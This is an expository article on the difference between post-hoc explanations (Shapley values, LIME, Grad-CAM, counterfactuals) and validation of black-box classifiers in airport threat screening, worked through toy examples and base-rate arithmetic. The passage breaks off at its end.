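# Explaining versus validating black-box classifiers in threat detection and safety-critical screening

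## How a screening classifier reaches an alarm, and three claims about it

A screening classifier is software that assigns a sensor reading to a class, usually "threat" or "harmless". The reading might be an X-ray scan of a suitcase, a radar image of a vehicle or a frame from a security camera. In older systems, engineers wrote the rules themselves. Newer systems fit their rules to labelled examples, usually with a neural network, which passes the input through many layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights during training. Anyone with access can inspect the weights, but nobody can tell from them why an input was classified as it was. A classifier whose computation is too complex for a person to follow is called a black-box classifier.

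People deciding whether to rely on a screening classifier can ask for two kinds of evidence. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure produces, often as a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image pushed the output towards "threat". Validation measures the system's error rates on cases with known answers, to judge whether it is fit for a stated use. Both are described as part of trustworthy AI, and it is easy to accept an explanation when the decision requires validation.

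Airports already run learned classifiers on real luggage. In January 2026, Frankfurt Airport's operator announced software that detects prohibited items in cabin bags and runs on more than 50 scanners, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*. In July, the airport at Maastricht switched on a hold-baggage system with "self-learning algorithms". Passenger Terminal Today's *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world to operate AI-driven CT* describes the system as the first of its kind in operation.

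### From the scanner to the alarm

*Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes how the explosive detection systems then installed at US airports scanned checked suitcases. All of them used computed tomography (CT), which hospitals use to image the body in slices. An X-ray tube and a bank of detectors turn around the suitcase about twice a second, and the detectors record how much of the beam gets through at each angle. Software corrects the readings for known distortions, such as scattered X-rays, and reconstructs cross-sectional images from them. Each point in an image is an estimate of how strongly the material there absorbs X-rays, which is closely related to its density. Scanners that use two X-ray energies can also estimate the material's effective atomic number.

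The CT measurement is not specific to explosives. A National Academies committee that studied false alarms from these machines wrote that "CT does not have the ability to detect explosives." Instead, a threat-detection algorithm infers their presence from the image. It first segments the image into separate objects, then computes features for each one, chiefly density, atomic number and mass, and compares them with the values of known explosives. The system alarms if density and atomic number fall inside the set window and there is enough mass to be dangerous.

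A learned classifier replaces some or all of these steps. *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes two designs for CT scans. One learns from a statistical description of each target material, so its developers can adapt it quickly to new threats. The other is a convolutional network, a neural network made for images, which the report calls more powerful but less agile because it needs a lot of training data. Most operational scanners still produce ordinary two-dimensional X-ray images. For these, the usual learned system draws a box around each suspect object and names its class (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025, *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*). In most of these designs, the model's last step is to output a score, a number that rises as the input comes to resemble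 the threats in its training data, and the system alarms when the score passes a threshold.

After an alarm, an officer looks at the flagged object on a screen and may clear it. If the officer doesn't clear it, the suitcase goes to an inspection room, where officers open it or swab it for traces of explosive. Whatever they cannot clear goes to a bomb disposal team. A suitcase with a region too dense for the X-rays skips this on-screen check and goes to the inspection room.

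Officers review only the suitcases that alarmed, so they can overturn a false alarm but can't catch a miss, because a suitcase that did not alarm goes to the aircraft. In cabin baggage screening, a person has looked at the images, but that is changing. Smiths Detection (2026) announced in April that European certification of its software clears the way for "alarm-only screening" at checkpoints, and Security World Market describes the purpose as letting operators bypass routine image review. At airports that adopt this mode, the classifier's misses in cabin bags will also go unseen, at least for the items the software covers.

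### Two error rates and one threshold

Two numbers describe how such a system errs. Its detection probability is the share of real threats on which it alarms. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items on which it alarms. (Usage in the field is loose. The National Academies committee keeps "false alarm rate" for false alarms divided by all bags scanned and calls the chance for an individual bag the "probability of false alarm". With threats as rare as they are, the two come out almost equal, provided that both count the same kinds of alarm.)

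US requirements for explosive detection limit these numbers. Martz and Crawford report that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, sets a minimum detection probability for each category of explosive, a higher minimum for the average over all categories, and a maximum for false alarms. The values are secret. Detection and false alarms must be limited together because a machine could avoid all misses by alarming on every bag, or avoid all false alarms by never alarming.

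Between those extremes, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of harmless bags and threat bags follow bell curves centred on 0 and 3.7 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because some toiletries and explosives resemble each other. A threshold of 2.05 catches 95% of threats and flags 2% of harmless bags. Raising it to 2.58 cuts the false alarm rate to 0.5%, but detection falls to 87%. Lowering it to 1.37 raises detection to 99%, but the false alarm rate rises to 8.5%.

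Moving the threshold doesn't change the curves. Only a better sensor or a better classifier can reduce their overlap. The physics matters as much as the software. When a large, cluttered suitcase leaves artefacts in the image, the density readings become imprecise. Engineers then have to widen the range of densities treated as suspicious to avoid missing threats, and more harmless objects fall within it.

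A classifier's score is a prediction, and choosing the threshold for an alarm is a separate decision that the classifier can't settle. Feddema (2021), in *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, complains that machine-learning projects often confuse the prediction problem with the decision problem. Whether a given score justifies holding a suitcase back depends on the burden of a search, the harm a missed bomb would do, and how often anyone packs a bomb.

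### What one alarm is worth

That last quantity, the base rate, has a large effect on how to read an alarm. Take 1,000,000 bags, 10 of which hold a threat, and a system with a detection probability of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.02. On average it alarms on 9.5 of the 10 threats. It also alarms on 2% of the 999,990 harmless bags, which is very nearly 20,000. So about 20,010 bags alarm and 9.5 of them deserve it: roughly one alarm in 2,100 is real. In general, with base rate π, detection probability D and false alarm rate F, the share of alarms that are real is

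$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection probability, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 50 harmless bags to about one in 105,000.

The three thresholds from the bell-curve illustration give the following results on the same million bags:

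| Threshold | Detection probability | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.87 | 0.005 | 8.7 | 5,000 | 1 in 580 |
| 2.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 9.5 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.085 | 9.9 | 85,000 | 1 in 8,600 |

Going from the middle row to the bottom row catches 0.4 more threats but raises 65,000 more alarms, which is about 160,000 extra searches per extra threat caught. That may be worth it if the threat is a bomb on an aircraft, but would be hard to justify for pocket knives.

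The numbers in the example are made up, but their scale is realistic. TSA (2025) counted 494 million checked bags in 2024, or 1.35 million a day, so the whole example fits into less than one day of American air travel. The nearest public figure to a real base rate is for guns. In a separate release, TSA (2025) reported that officers found 7.4 firearms per million people screened at checkpoints that year. That figure excludes any guns they missed, and bombs are presumably far rarer than guns.

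Overall accuracy is almost uninformative in this setting. The example system classifies 98% of bags correctly, but a system that never alarms would classify 99.999% correctly and miss every threat. Figures from research datasets can also mislead. SIXray, a public collection of more than a million X-ray images, has a reputation for representing the rarity of threats realistically, but according to Cani and colleagues 0.85% of its images contain an illicit object, which is 850 times the base rate in the example. On SIXray's mix of images, a system with the same detection probability and false alarm rate as the example system would be right in about 29% of its alarms, solely because illicit objects are more common there.

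Each additional percentage point in the false alarm rate also costs the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time, according to a TSA estimate cited by the National Academies committee. At 2024 screening volumes, a percentage point means nearly five million more bags to resolve. The committee also cites studies suggesting that screeners come to expect alarms to be false, and so become less likely to recognise a real one.

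### What makes the setting high-consequence

Rarity is one of several features that set threat detection apart from a task like sorting holiday photographs. The most obvious is that a miss can kill people. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear deterrence and other national security problems, list others in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024): sparse and incomplete data, the need to extrapolate beyond those data, decisions under time pressure, and adversaries.

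Routine screening produces a lot of information about false alarms and hardly any about misses. When an officer opens a flagged suitcase and finds shampoo, the operator learns that the alarm was false, but when a suitcase passes without an alarm, the operator usually learns nothing. According to the committee, airports recorded much of the false-alarm data, but nobody analysed it comprehensively. Deliberate tests can fill part of the gap, but testing with live explosives in airports is not feasible, according to Passenger Terminal Today's account of a government audit.

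Adversaries also have good reason to avoid resembling the training data. Feddema describes this problem in automatic target recognition, where software identifies vehicles or weapons from sensor images. The available examples are few and probably disguised, and the adversary saves its distinctive capabilities and tactics for war, so the developer cannot collect data on them beforehand. Smugglers pose a milder form of the same problem. Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026) describes an Australian classifier that found 95% of shark fins, 96% of seahorses and 86% of sea cucumbers in test scans of baggage. The team made nearly 300 scans using samples from real seizures, wrapped in clothes or tin or hidden inside toys. Vanessa Pirotta, who led the study, said they could only mock up scenarios "based on what has been detected before", so the data exclude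 any method of concealment that has always worked. The article also lists false positives as a limitation but gives no rate for them, and without one nobody can say how many of the system's alarms would be real.

### Three claims about one alarm

Suppose the suitcase triggers an alarm, and an explanation tool highlights a block of material beside the shoes. An engineer says that the system picked out the block, that the block has the density of plastic explosive, and that the system therefore works. These three claims need different evidence.

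The claim that the block produced the alarm is about a computation. It is true if the block's pixels drove the score up, whatever the block is made of. This is the claim that post-hoc explanation addresses. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Accuracy of ML Explanations for Model Credibility*, say that the job of explainability is to describe the decision process behind a prediction, and that existing methods lack rigour in verifying their own correctness. An explanation of a black box only approximates it, so even this modest claim needs checking.

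Whether density is the right criterion is a question about explosives, so studying the classifier cannot settle it. That takes someone who knows the chemistry and how people build and hide bombs, and such experts sometimes settle it before training begins. The Livermore report mentions that US guidelines forbid using a threat's shape as a detection criterion, presumably because a bomber can mould an explosive into any shape. A classifier that relied on shape might do well on every bomb in the collection and fail on a new one.

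The claim that the system works covers all the bags it screens, and nobody will ever inspect nearly all of them or explain the system's decisions about them. It means that the system errs rarely enough in use, where the acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of each kind of error. The evidence is a count of hits, misses and false alarms on cases that have known answers and resemble those the system will screen. Sandia National Laboratories describes the validation question as whether predictions agree with "ground truth data that was not used during training". Statistical methods determine how many cases are needed to support a given error rate.

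Older, rule-based explosive detectors show that these claims are separate. Nobody needed an explanation tool to learn that density, atomic number and mass drove a basic threshold rule, since engineers had written it that way. There was also little doubt that these features were sensible, given the physics of explosives. Yet the false alarm rate was high, because creams, gels and other harmless items can share the density and atomic number of explosives. Nobody could have worked out how high from the rule alone, as the rate depends on what passengers pack. The government's testing laboratory measured error rates by running two sets of bags through each machine, one with a threat in every bag and one with none, and counting the alarms. It could have done this without knowing how the machines worked.

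The claims can still bear on one another. If the coloured region had been the baggage tag instead of the block, the engineer would have good reason to distrust a test in which all the threat bags carried the same tag. The explanation would then be a reason to run a better test, but it would not supply the error rate.

Practitioners in homeland security have begun to make a similar distinction, though not always the same one. Mark Bailey, a former intelligence analyst, argues in HSToday's *Why Explainable AI Is Not Enough for Homeland Security Operations* that a system can explain why it assigned a high score and still leave its operators without evidence. By evidence he means a record, which reviewers can replay and challenge, of which data changed, when they changed and from which sources. That would be valuable after an incident, but it concerns only the grounds for a single warning. A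 system could keep perfect records of warnings that are wrong 2,099 times in 2,100. Bailey also cites the US standards institute NIST, which separates transparency (what happened), explainability (how the system reached its output) and interpretability (why the output matters in context). NIST lists validity and reliability as a separate characteristic.

### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

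Sandia's engineers distinguish trust, trustworthiness and credibility when describing how evidence leads to reliance on a model. In Acquesta's definitions, trust is a state of the decision maker, who trusts a model when they build its predictions into their decisions. Trustworthiness is a state of the model, whose developers know its biases, have accounted for them, and can establish how to interpret or explain it. Credibility is the underlying technical basis, which consists of verification (checking that the software computes what it should), validation, uncertainty quantification and data quality. In *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024) apply two of these terms to explanations, where trustworthiness concerns the decision maker and the credibility of the explanation method concerns the developer.

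Credibility is meant to lead to trustworthy models, which may then establish trust. Acquesta warns against reasoning in the other direction, since trust in a model does not guarantee that anyone has established its credibility. An officer can come to rely on a classifier because its overlays look sensible, or because it has been right about items like shampoo all week, even when the site has no measured detection probability for it.

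The scheme comes from conference slides and posters, and it is not quite settled. Acquesta's slides of May 2024 present explainability as a mark of trustworthiness. *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, March 2025) instead uses it to illustrate trust, with the example of a decision maker who integrates explainability into decisions. Its example of trustworthiness is a model that a red team (people paid to attack it) has tested for security. Both versions place validation under credibility. The same group holds that because explanations are approximations of a model, their own credibility must be assessed before anyone relies on them.

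## What post-hoc explanation methods compute

Most explanation software changes the input and records how the classifier's score changes. It hides a region of the scan, or replaces a measured density with another value, and runs the classifier again. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods work this way. The methods differ in how they remove an input feature, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the results for each feature. Gradient methods also measure how the score responds to a change in the input, but the change is very small and no feature is removed.

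A local explanation covers one output, such as the alarm on one suitcase, while a global explanation covers a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Methods also differ in whether they use true labels, the record of which bags actually held a threat. Without labels, a method describes correct and incorrect outputs in the same way.

| Method | Scope | Question it answers | Uses true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
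| Permutation importance | Whole model | How much does the model's error grow when this feature is scrambled? | Yes |
| Shapley values | One output | How do the features share the gap between this score and a reference score? | Not in the usual form |
| Gradient map | One output | How fast would the score change if this feature rose slightly? | No |
| Grad-CAM | One output | Where in the image are the patterns that tend to raise this class's score? | No |
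| LIME | One output | Which simple weighted sum best imitates the model near this input? | No |
| Counterfactual example | One output | What is the smallest change to the input that would change the decision? | No |

A toy classifier with two inputs, density *d* and effective atomic number *z*, makes the differences concrete. On both scales, 0 is the value for an ordinary harmless object and 1 is the value for a suspect block in one particular suitcase. The alarm score is

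$$f(d,z) = 0.1 + 0.4d + 0.4dz$$

An ordinary object scores 0.1. Giving it the block's density raises the score to 0.5, giving it only the block's atomic number leaves the score at 0.1, and giving it both raises the score to 0.9. Atomic number therefore affects the score only when the object is dense. The formula is short enough to understand without software, so it is easy to check each method's explanation against it.

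### Permutation importance

Permutation importance requires a trained model and a set of labelled cases. An analyst first measures the model's average loss, a number for how far its outputs miss the true labels. The analyst then shuffles one feature across the cases, so that each suitcase gets some other suitcase's density, leaves everything else alone and measures the loss again. For *N* cases with inputs $x_n$ and labels $y_n$, the importance of feature *j* is

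$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(y_n, f(x_n^{(j)})\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(y_n, f(x_n)\big)$$

where *L* is the loss and $x_n^{(j)}$ is case *n* with a shuffled value of feature *j*. If a classifier misjudges 4% of the cases before the shuffle and 30% afterwards, the feature's importance is 0.26.

Permutation importance uses labels, so it partly reflects correctness, but the subtraction removes the error rate itself. If permuting a feature raises one classifier's error rate from 1% to 11% and another's from 40% to 50%, the feature's importance is 0.1 for both. Choosing which classifier to install requires the second term of the formula, the original error rate, which is an ordinary test result.

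A feature can also determine every output and still have no importance in this sense, because the method measures how much a model's accuracy on a given set of cases depends on the feature, not how much its outputs do. For example, a classifier might alarm on every suitcase with a red tag, in a dataset where tags have nothing to do with threats. Shuffling the tags changes many individual outputs but leaves the error rate about the same, so the tag's importance is close to zero. It can even be negative if the model happens to do better with the tags shuffled.

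### Shapley values and the choice of reference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the explanation tool SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the features as players and divides the model's score among them.

The calculation needs a way to represent a missing feature. A suitcase can't have no density, so the simplest version borrows the density of some reference input. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the features in the set *S* keep their measured values and all the others take the reference's values. With *n* features in the full set *N*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

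$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

To compute the attribution for feature *i*, the method starts from the reference, restores the measured values one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in the score when feature *i* is restored.

The toy classifier's two features can be put back in only two orders. With an ordinary object as the reference, putting density back first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, and putting atomic number back then raises it to 0.9. If atomic number goes back first, the score stays at 0.1, and density then raises it to 0.9. Density's average increase is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, and atomic number's is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. These add up to 0.8, the difference between the suitcase's score and the reference's.

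Now let the reference be a harmless object that is already as dense as the suspect block:

| Values taken from the suitcase | Score with ordinary reference | Score with dense reference |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Density alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Atomic number alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of density** | **0.6** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of atomic number** | **0.2** | **0.4** |

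Changing the reference has reduced density's share from the larger one to zero, even though the classifier and the suitcase are the same. Both results are correct. The first explains why the block scores higher than an ordinary object, and the second explains why it scores higher than a dense one. If a display shows an officer "density: 0.6" without naming the reference, the officer can't tell which comparison the number explains.

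Neither result shows whether 0.9 was the right score. The shares would be the same whether the block was plastic explosive or marzipan, because the calculation uses four scores and no labels.

There is no standard reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices as all zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training set, and a modified copy of the input, such as a blurred image. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a neutral reference, which would settle the choice, may not exist. For neural networks that model physical systems, *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends an average for quantities like density, where zero is physically inadmissible. It also recommends always reporting the reference with the attribution, because attributions made with different references may not even correlate.

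Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated Shapley values for three regions of radar images of military vehicles: the target, its radar shadow, and the surrounding clutter. They used low-level random noise as the reference because it resembled none of the three regions, whereas a region filled with zeros could pass for a shadow, which is dark in a radar image. They explained the score for the vehicle's true class, so the label determined which of the network's scores they divided up, but the Shapley values still did not measure whether the network had identified the vehicle correctly.

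With three regions, a full calculation takes eight runs of the classifier per image. Treating each pixel as its own region would give a 100 by 100 pixel image 2<sup>10,000</sup> subsets, so practical tools group pixels or sample a small fraction of the subsets. For gamma-ray spectra, *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses both shortcuts. Its procedure hides random bands of energies by drawing a smooth line between each band's endpoints, which removes a peak but keeps the slope beneath it.

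Averaging the sizes of Shapley values over many suitcases gives a global ranking of features, still without labels. Other versions divide up the loss instead of the score and do need labels; Covert and colleagues list LossSHAP and SAGE among them. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "Shapley" alone whether an importance figure relates to accuracy.

### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

A gradient map needs no reference, but it needs access to the network's internals. For each input $x_i$, the software computes $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score would rise if that input rose slightly. For the toy classifier, the gradients at the suspect block are 0.4 + 0.4*z* = 0.8 for density and 0.4*d* = 0.4 for atomic number. These are slopes at one point and don't add up to the score. A feature that has already pushed the score to its ceiling has a gradient near zero, however much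 it contributed, because increasing it slightly would barely change the score.

Integrated Gradients deals with that by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This method also uses a reference input, and its results depend on which one is chosen. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats the method as an extension of the Shapley value to continuous inputs. The two methods give the same answers on the toy classifier, 0.6 and 0.2 with the ordinary object as the reference and 0 and 0.4 with the dense one, but they can disagree on more irregular functions.

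Grad-CAM produces the smooth coloured overlays that often accompany image classifiers. It applies only to convolutional networks, as Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, point out in their review of explanation methods for security. Such a network slides small pattern detectors across the image, and detector *k* produces a map $A^k$ of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of class *c*'s score with respect to each of the *Z* positions in that map and averages them into a single weight for the detector. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

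$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The software stretches $M^c$ to the size of the image and colours it. In a standard image network, $M^c$ may have only 7 by 7 cells, so the overlay's smooth outline comes mostly from the stretching. Such a coarse overlay may not separate a block of material from the shoes beside it. Setting negative values to zero also removes every region that lowered the score, so an officer sees only the evidence for a threat.

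### LIME's local linear model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed replacing the black box, near one input, with a model simple enough to read. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies *u* of the input *x*, scores each one with the classifier, and fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of the features, to those scores:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{u} \pi_x(u)\,\big(f(u) - g(u)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

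Here $\pi_x(u)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps *g* short. The method returns the fitted coefficients of *g* as the explanation.

The coefficients depend on which altered copies count as close to the original. Suppose the copies of the suspect block switch density and atomic number on and off, where "off" means the ordinary object's value, and the fit has no penalty. If all four combinations have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.6 for density and 0.2 for atomic number, which are again the Shapley values. If each switched-off feature multiplies a copy's weight by a quarter, they become 0.72 and 0.32. As that factor shrinks towards zero, they approach 0.8 and 0.4, which is the gradient. The same alarm on the same suitcase can therefore have any of these explanations, depending on a software setting the officer at the screen is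 unlikely to know about.

The fit is also only approximate. With equal weights, the fitted sum is off by 0.1 on each of the four scores, because no weighted sum can represent the fact that atomic number matters only in dense objects.

### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is an altered input, as close as possible to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different class. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare several formulations. Some search for the nearest input in the other class. Another trades distance against how near the score comes to a target *t*:

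$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lambda\,\big(f(u) - t\big)^2 + \text{dist}(x,u)$$

where λ sets the balance between the two.

With the toy classifier's alarm threshold at 0.6, the nearest point at which the score falls to the threshold depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, that point has a density of 0.625 and an unchanged atomic number. If distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, it has a density of about 0.66 and an atomic number of about 0.88. Rescaling either axis would change the nearest point again.

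Both points correctly describe where the classifier's boundary lies, but there may be no material with either combination of properties. Laugel and colleagues found that classifiers can contain pockets of one class where that class has no training data, and that search methods return counterfactuals from those pockets. They call a counterfactual justified if an unbroken path of inputs in the same predicted class connects it to a correctly classified training example. A counterfactual for a real bomb also shows how to get it through the scanner, so operators have good reason not to share such examples widely.

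### Inputs that vary together

Permutation and sampling methods combine values from different inputs, and the result may be something no real object could produce. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a dataset with columns for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling one column forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men. Sensor data are especially prone to this problem. Neighbouring points in a spectrum rise and fall together because a single peak covers many of them. Replacing one point in the middle of a peak with a value from another spectrum creates a spike or notch one channel wide, which may be narrower than anything the detector can record. The classifier still returns a score, but its training provides almost no basis for that score.

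The toy classifier shows how much this can matter. Suppose that density and atomic number always go together in real luggage. Half of the test bags hold ordinary objects with both values at 0, and half hold threats with both at 1. A rival classifier ignores density and uses the formula 0.1 + 0.8*z*. Both classifiers give every harmless bag 0.1 and every threat 0.9, so no test on these bags can tell them apart. Their permutation importances, with squared error as the loss, are very different:

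| Classifier | Importance of density | Importance of atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.4*d* + 0.4*dz* | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 + 0.8*z* | 0 | 0.40 |

The difference comes entirely from shuffled bags that have one property without the other. The figures describe the two formulas correctly, but they don't show how the classifiers differ on real luggage unless real bags eventually include an object with that combination.

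Hooker and Mentch measured the distortion in models trained on data. They simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients and gave two of the features a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same coefficients, and often above one with a larger coefficient. Linear models gave the right ranking because they continue in a straight line into regions without data. The random forests and neural networks extrapolated badly into those regions.

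SHAP has the same weakness, according to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). In *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, a Sandia study of explanations for cybersecurity, Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2021) likewise warn that treating features as independent produces data that are "not physically realizable". They devised a sampling method that preserves correlations but found that it needs many more samples as the number of features grows.

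One remedy is to replace a missing feature only with values that fit the features still present. This gives a conditional Shapley value, which Sarpong and Commey note matches the usual kind only if the features are independent. It avoids impossible inputs, but a feature can then receive credit for what it reveals about another. In luggage where density and atomic number always go together, a bag's density reveals its atomic number. The rival classifier would therefore credit density with 0.2 of the 0.4 gap between a threat's score and the average score, although density does not appear in its formula. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in a diabetes model that did not use seven of its ten inputs, all of which received some credit. An analyst has to choose between querying the model on impossible bags and accepting credit for features it never uses. Training a new model without the feature avoids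 both problems, but this only shows whether a model can do without the feature. The model in the scanner may still rely on it.

For spectra and other curves, analysts can choose better features. Functional principal component analysis rewrites each curve as the average curve μ plus a weighted sum of standard shapes:

$$x(t) = \mu(t) + \sum_k c_k\,\varphi_k(t)$$

The first shape $\varphi_1$ accounts for as much of the variation among the curves as one shape can, and each later shape accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The weights $c_k$ are uncorrelated across the dataset. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions for Functional Data Using Principal Component Analysis* (Goode, Ries and Zollweg, 2020) trains a neural network on these weights and applies permutation importance to them, with simulated light signatures from explosions as the test case. Shuffling a weight changes the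 amount of one shape across the whole curve instead of putting a spike at one point. The analyst then plots the important shapes to see what they represent.

This only reduces the problem, because uncorrelated weights can still depend on each other in more complicated ways, and a shuffle may still produce an impossible curve, such as one with negative brightness. The explanation is also only as clear as the shapes, and Goode and colleagues warn that the later ones are likely to be harder to interpret. *An Explainable Pipeline for Machine Learning with Functional Data* (Goode, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to shapes that also capture sideways shifts, as when a peak moves along the axis. One of its applications is identifying explosives in hyperspectral CT, which records absorption at many X-ray energies.

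The network in these studies takes the weights as its input, so developers have to adopt the approach before training. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for existing classifiers. An expert divides the spectrum into zones with chemical meaning, the first principal component summarises each zone, and the method ranks zones instead of single points. In tests on X-ray fluorescence and gamma-ray spectra, its rankings reflected the models' behaviour about as well as those from SHAP and permutation importance. Its gains were in stability and in agreement with known chemistry.

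## Whether an explanation is true of the model

Unlike the toy classifier, a large neural network has no one-line formula to check an explanation against, so anyone who wants to rely on an explanation has to test it in other ways.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it agrees with what a domain expert expects. An explanation can easily have one without the other. If a network raised an alarm because of a baggage tag, an overlay on the tag would be faithful but look absurd to a bomb technician, while an overlay on the block of explosive beside it would be plausible but false. Judging explanations by eye therefore rewards plausibility rather than faithfulness. Smith and colleagues, in their Sandia study of cybersecurity classifiers, warn that human judgements of fidelity may favour persuasive explanations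 over accurate ones.

Even a correct number can mislead a reader who misunderstands what it measures. For example, density gets a Shapley value of 0 when the reference is dense, but this doesn't mean that density has no effect on the score. A test of faithfulness therefore has to start with a definite claim about the model, such as "hiding this region will lower the score more than hiding any other".

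### Four tests and what they can miss

The crudest test is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the overlay hardly changes, it did not depend on what the network had learned. Some methods fail this test. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods gave reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

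Both sets of Shapley values for the toy classifier, the one with the ordinary reference and the one with the dense reference, would pass this test, because scrambling the classifier's coefficients would change both. The test therefore can't help anyone choose between them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that such checks can exclude unreasonable methods but can't show which of two reasonable ones is more correct. They also trained the same type of classifier twice on breast cancer data, once with the real labels, reaching 96% accuracy, and once with random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart. Both explanations may have been faithful, since a classifier trained on random labels still computes something, but a doctor would have had trouble using them to tell which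 classifier had learned anything about cancer.

Deletion tests check an explanation's ranking of features by removing the highest-ranked ones and recording how far the score falls, usually alongside a run that removes features at random. But hiding part of a scan can create an unrealistic image, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The analyst must also choose a reference to replace what was removed. Replacing the suspect block's density with an ordinary object's lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, while using a dense object's leaves it at 0.9. The test therefore tends to confirm whichever explanation used the same reference.

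Tests that delete one feature at a time can also be misleading when the model has backup features. Suppose a scanner takes two views of each bag and its classifier uses whichever view scores higher. If both views show a gun and get the same score, deleting either one leaves the classifier's score unchanged. The test would then count against an explanation that correctly gives each view half of the credit.

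Retraining without the feature avoids unrealistic inputs but tests a different model. Smith and colleagues used retraining as their ground truth in a small experiment with eight simulated features, two of which were correlated and one of which separated the classes slightly. A random forest was 70.7% accurate on data with the slight separation and 86.6% accurate without it. The separating feature was therefore harmful by the retraining test, although the forest trained with it presumably relied on it.

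An analyst can also build a model whose workings are known in advance and test whether the explanation method recovers them. This comes closest to checking an explanation against a correct answer, although that answer still depends on how importance is defined. Success on an equation with four variables is also weak evidence that the method will correctly explain a network that classifies X-ray images.

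Finally, an analyst can run several methods and compare their results. Bordt and colleagues did this for one person's prediction in a standard income dataset. SHAP gave a large share to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactual examples ranked the ninth feature highest. The methods measure different things, so this disagreement doesn't prove that either was wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right either. On the toy classifier, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME with equal weights all gave 0.6 to density and 0.2 to atomic number, but none showed that atomic number has no effect in an ordinary object.

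### Sandia's experiments with known answers

Smith and colleagues used known equations to measure how far explanations depart from the truth. They defined the fidelity of an explanation for feature *j* as

$$F_j = 1 - |\phi_j - \hat\phi_j|$$

where $\phi_j$ is the feature's true Shapley value, $\hat\phi_j$ is the importance that the explanation method reports, and both are on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect explanation scores 1 on every feature.

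They began with two equations:

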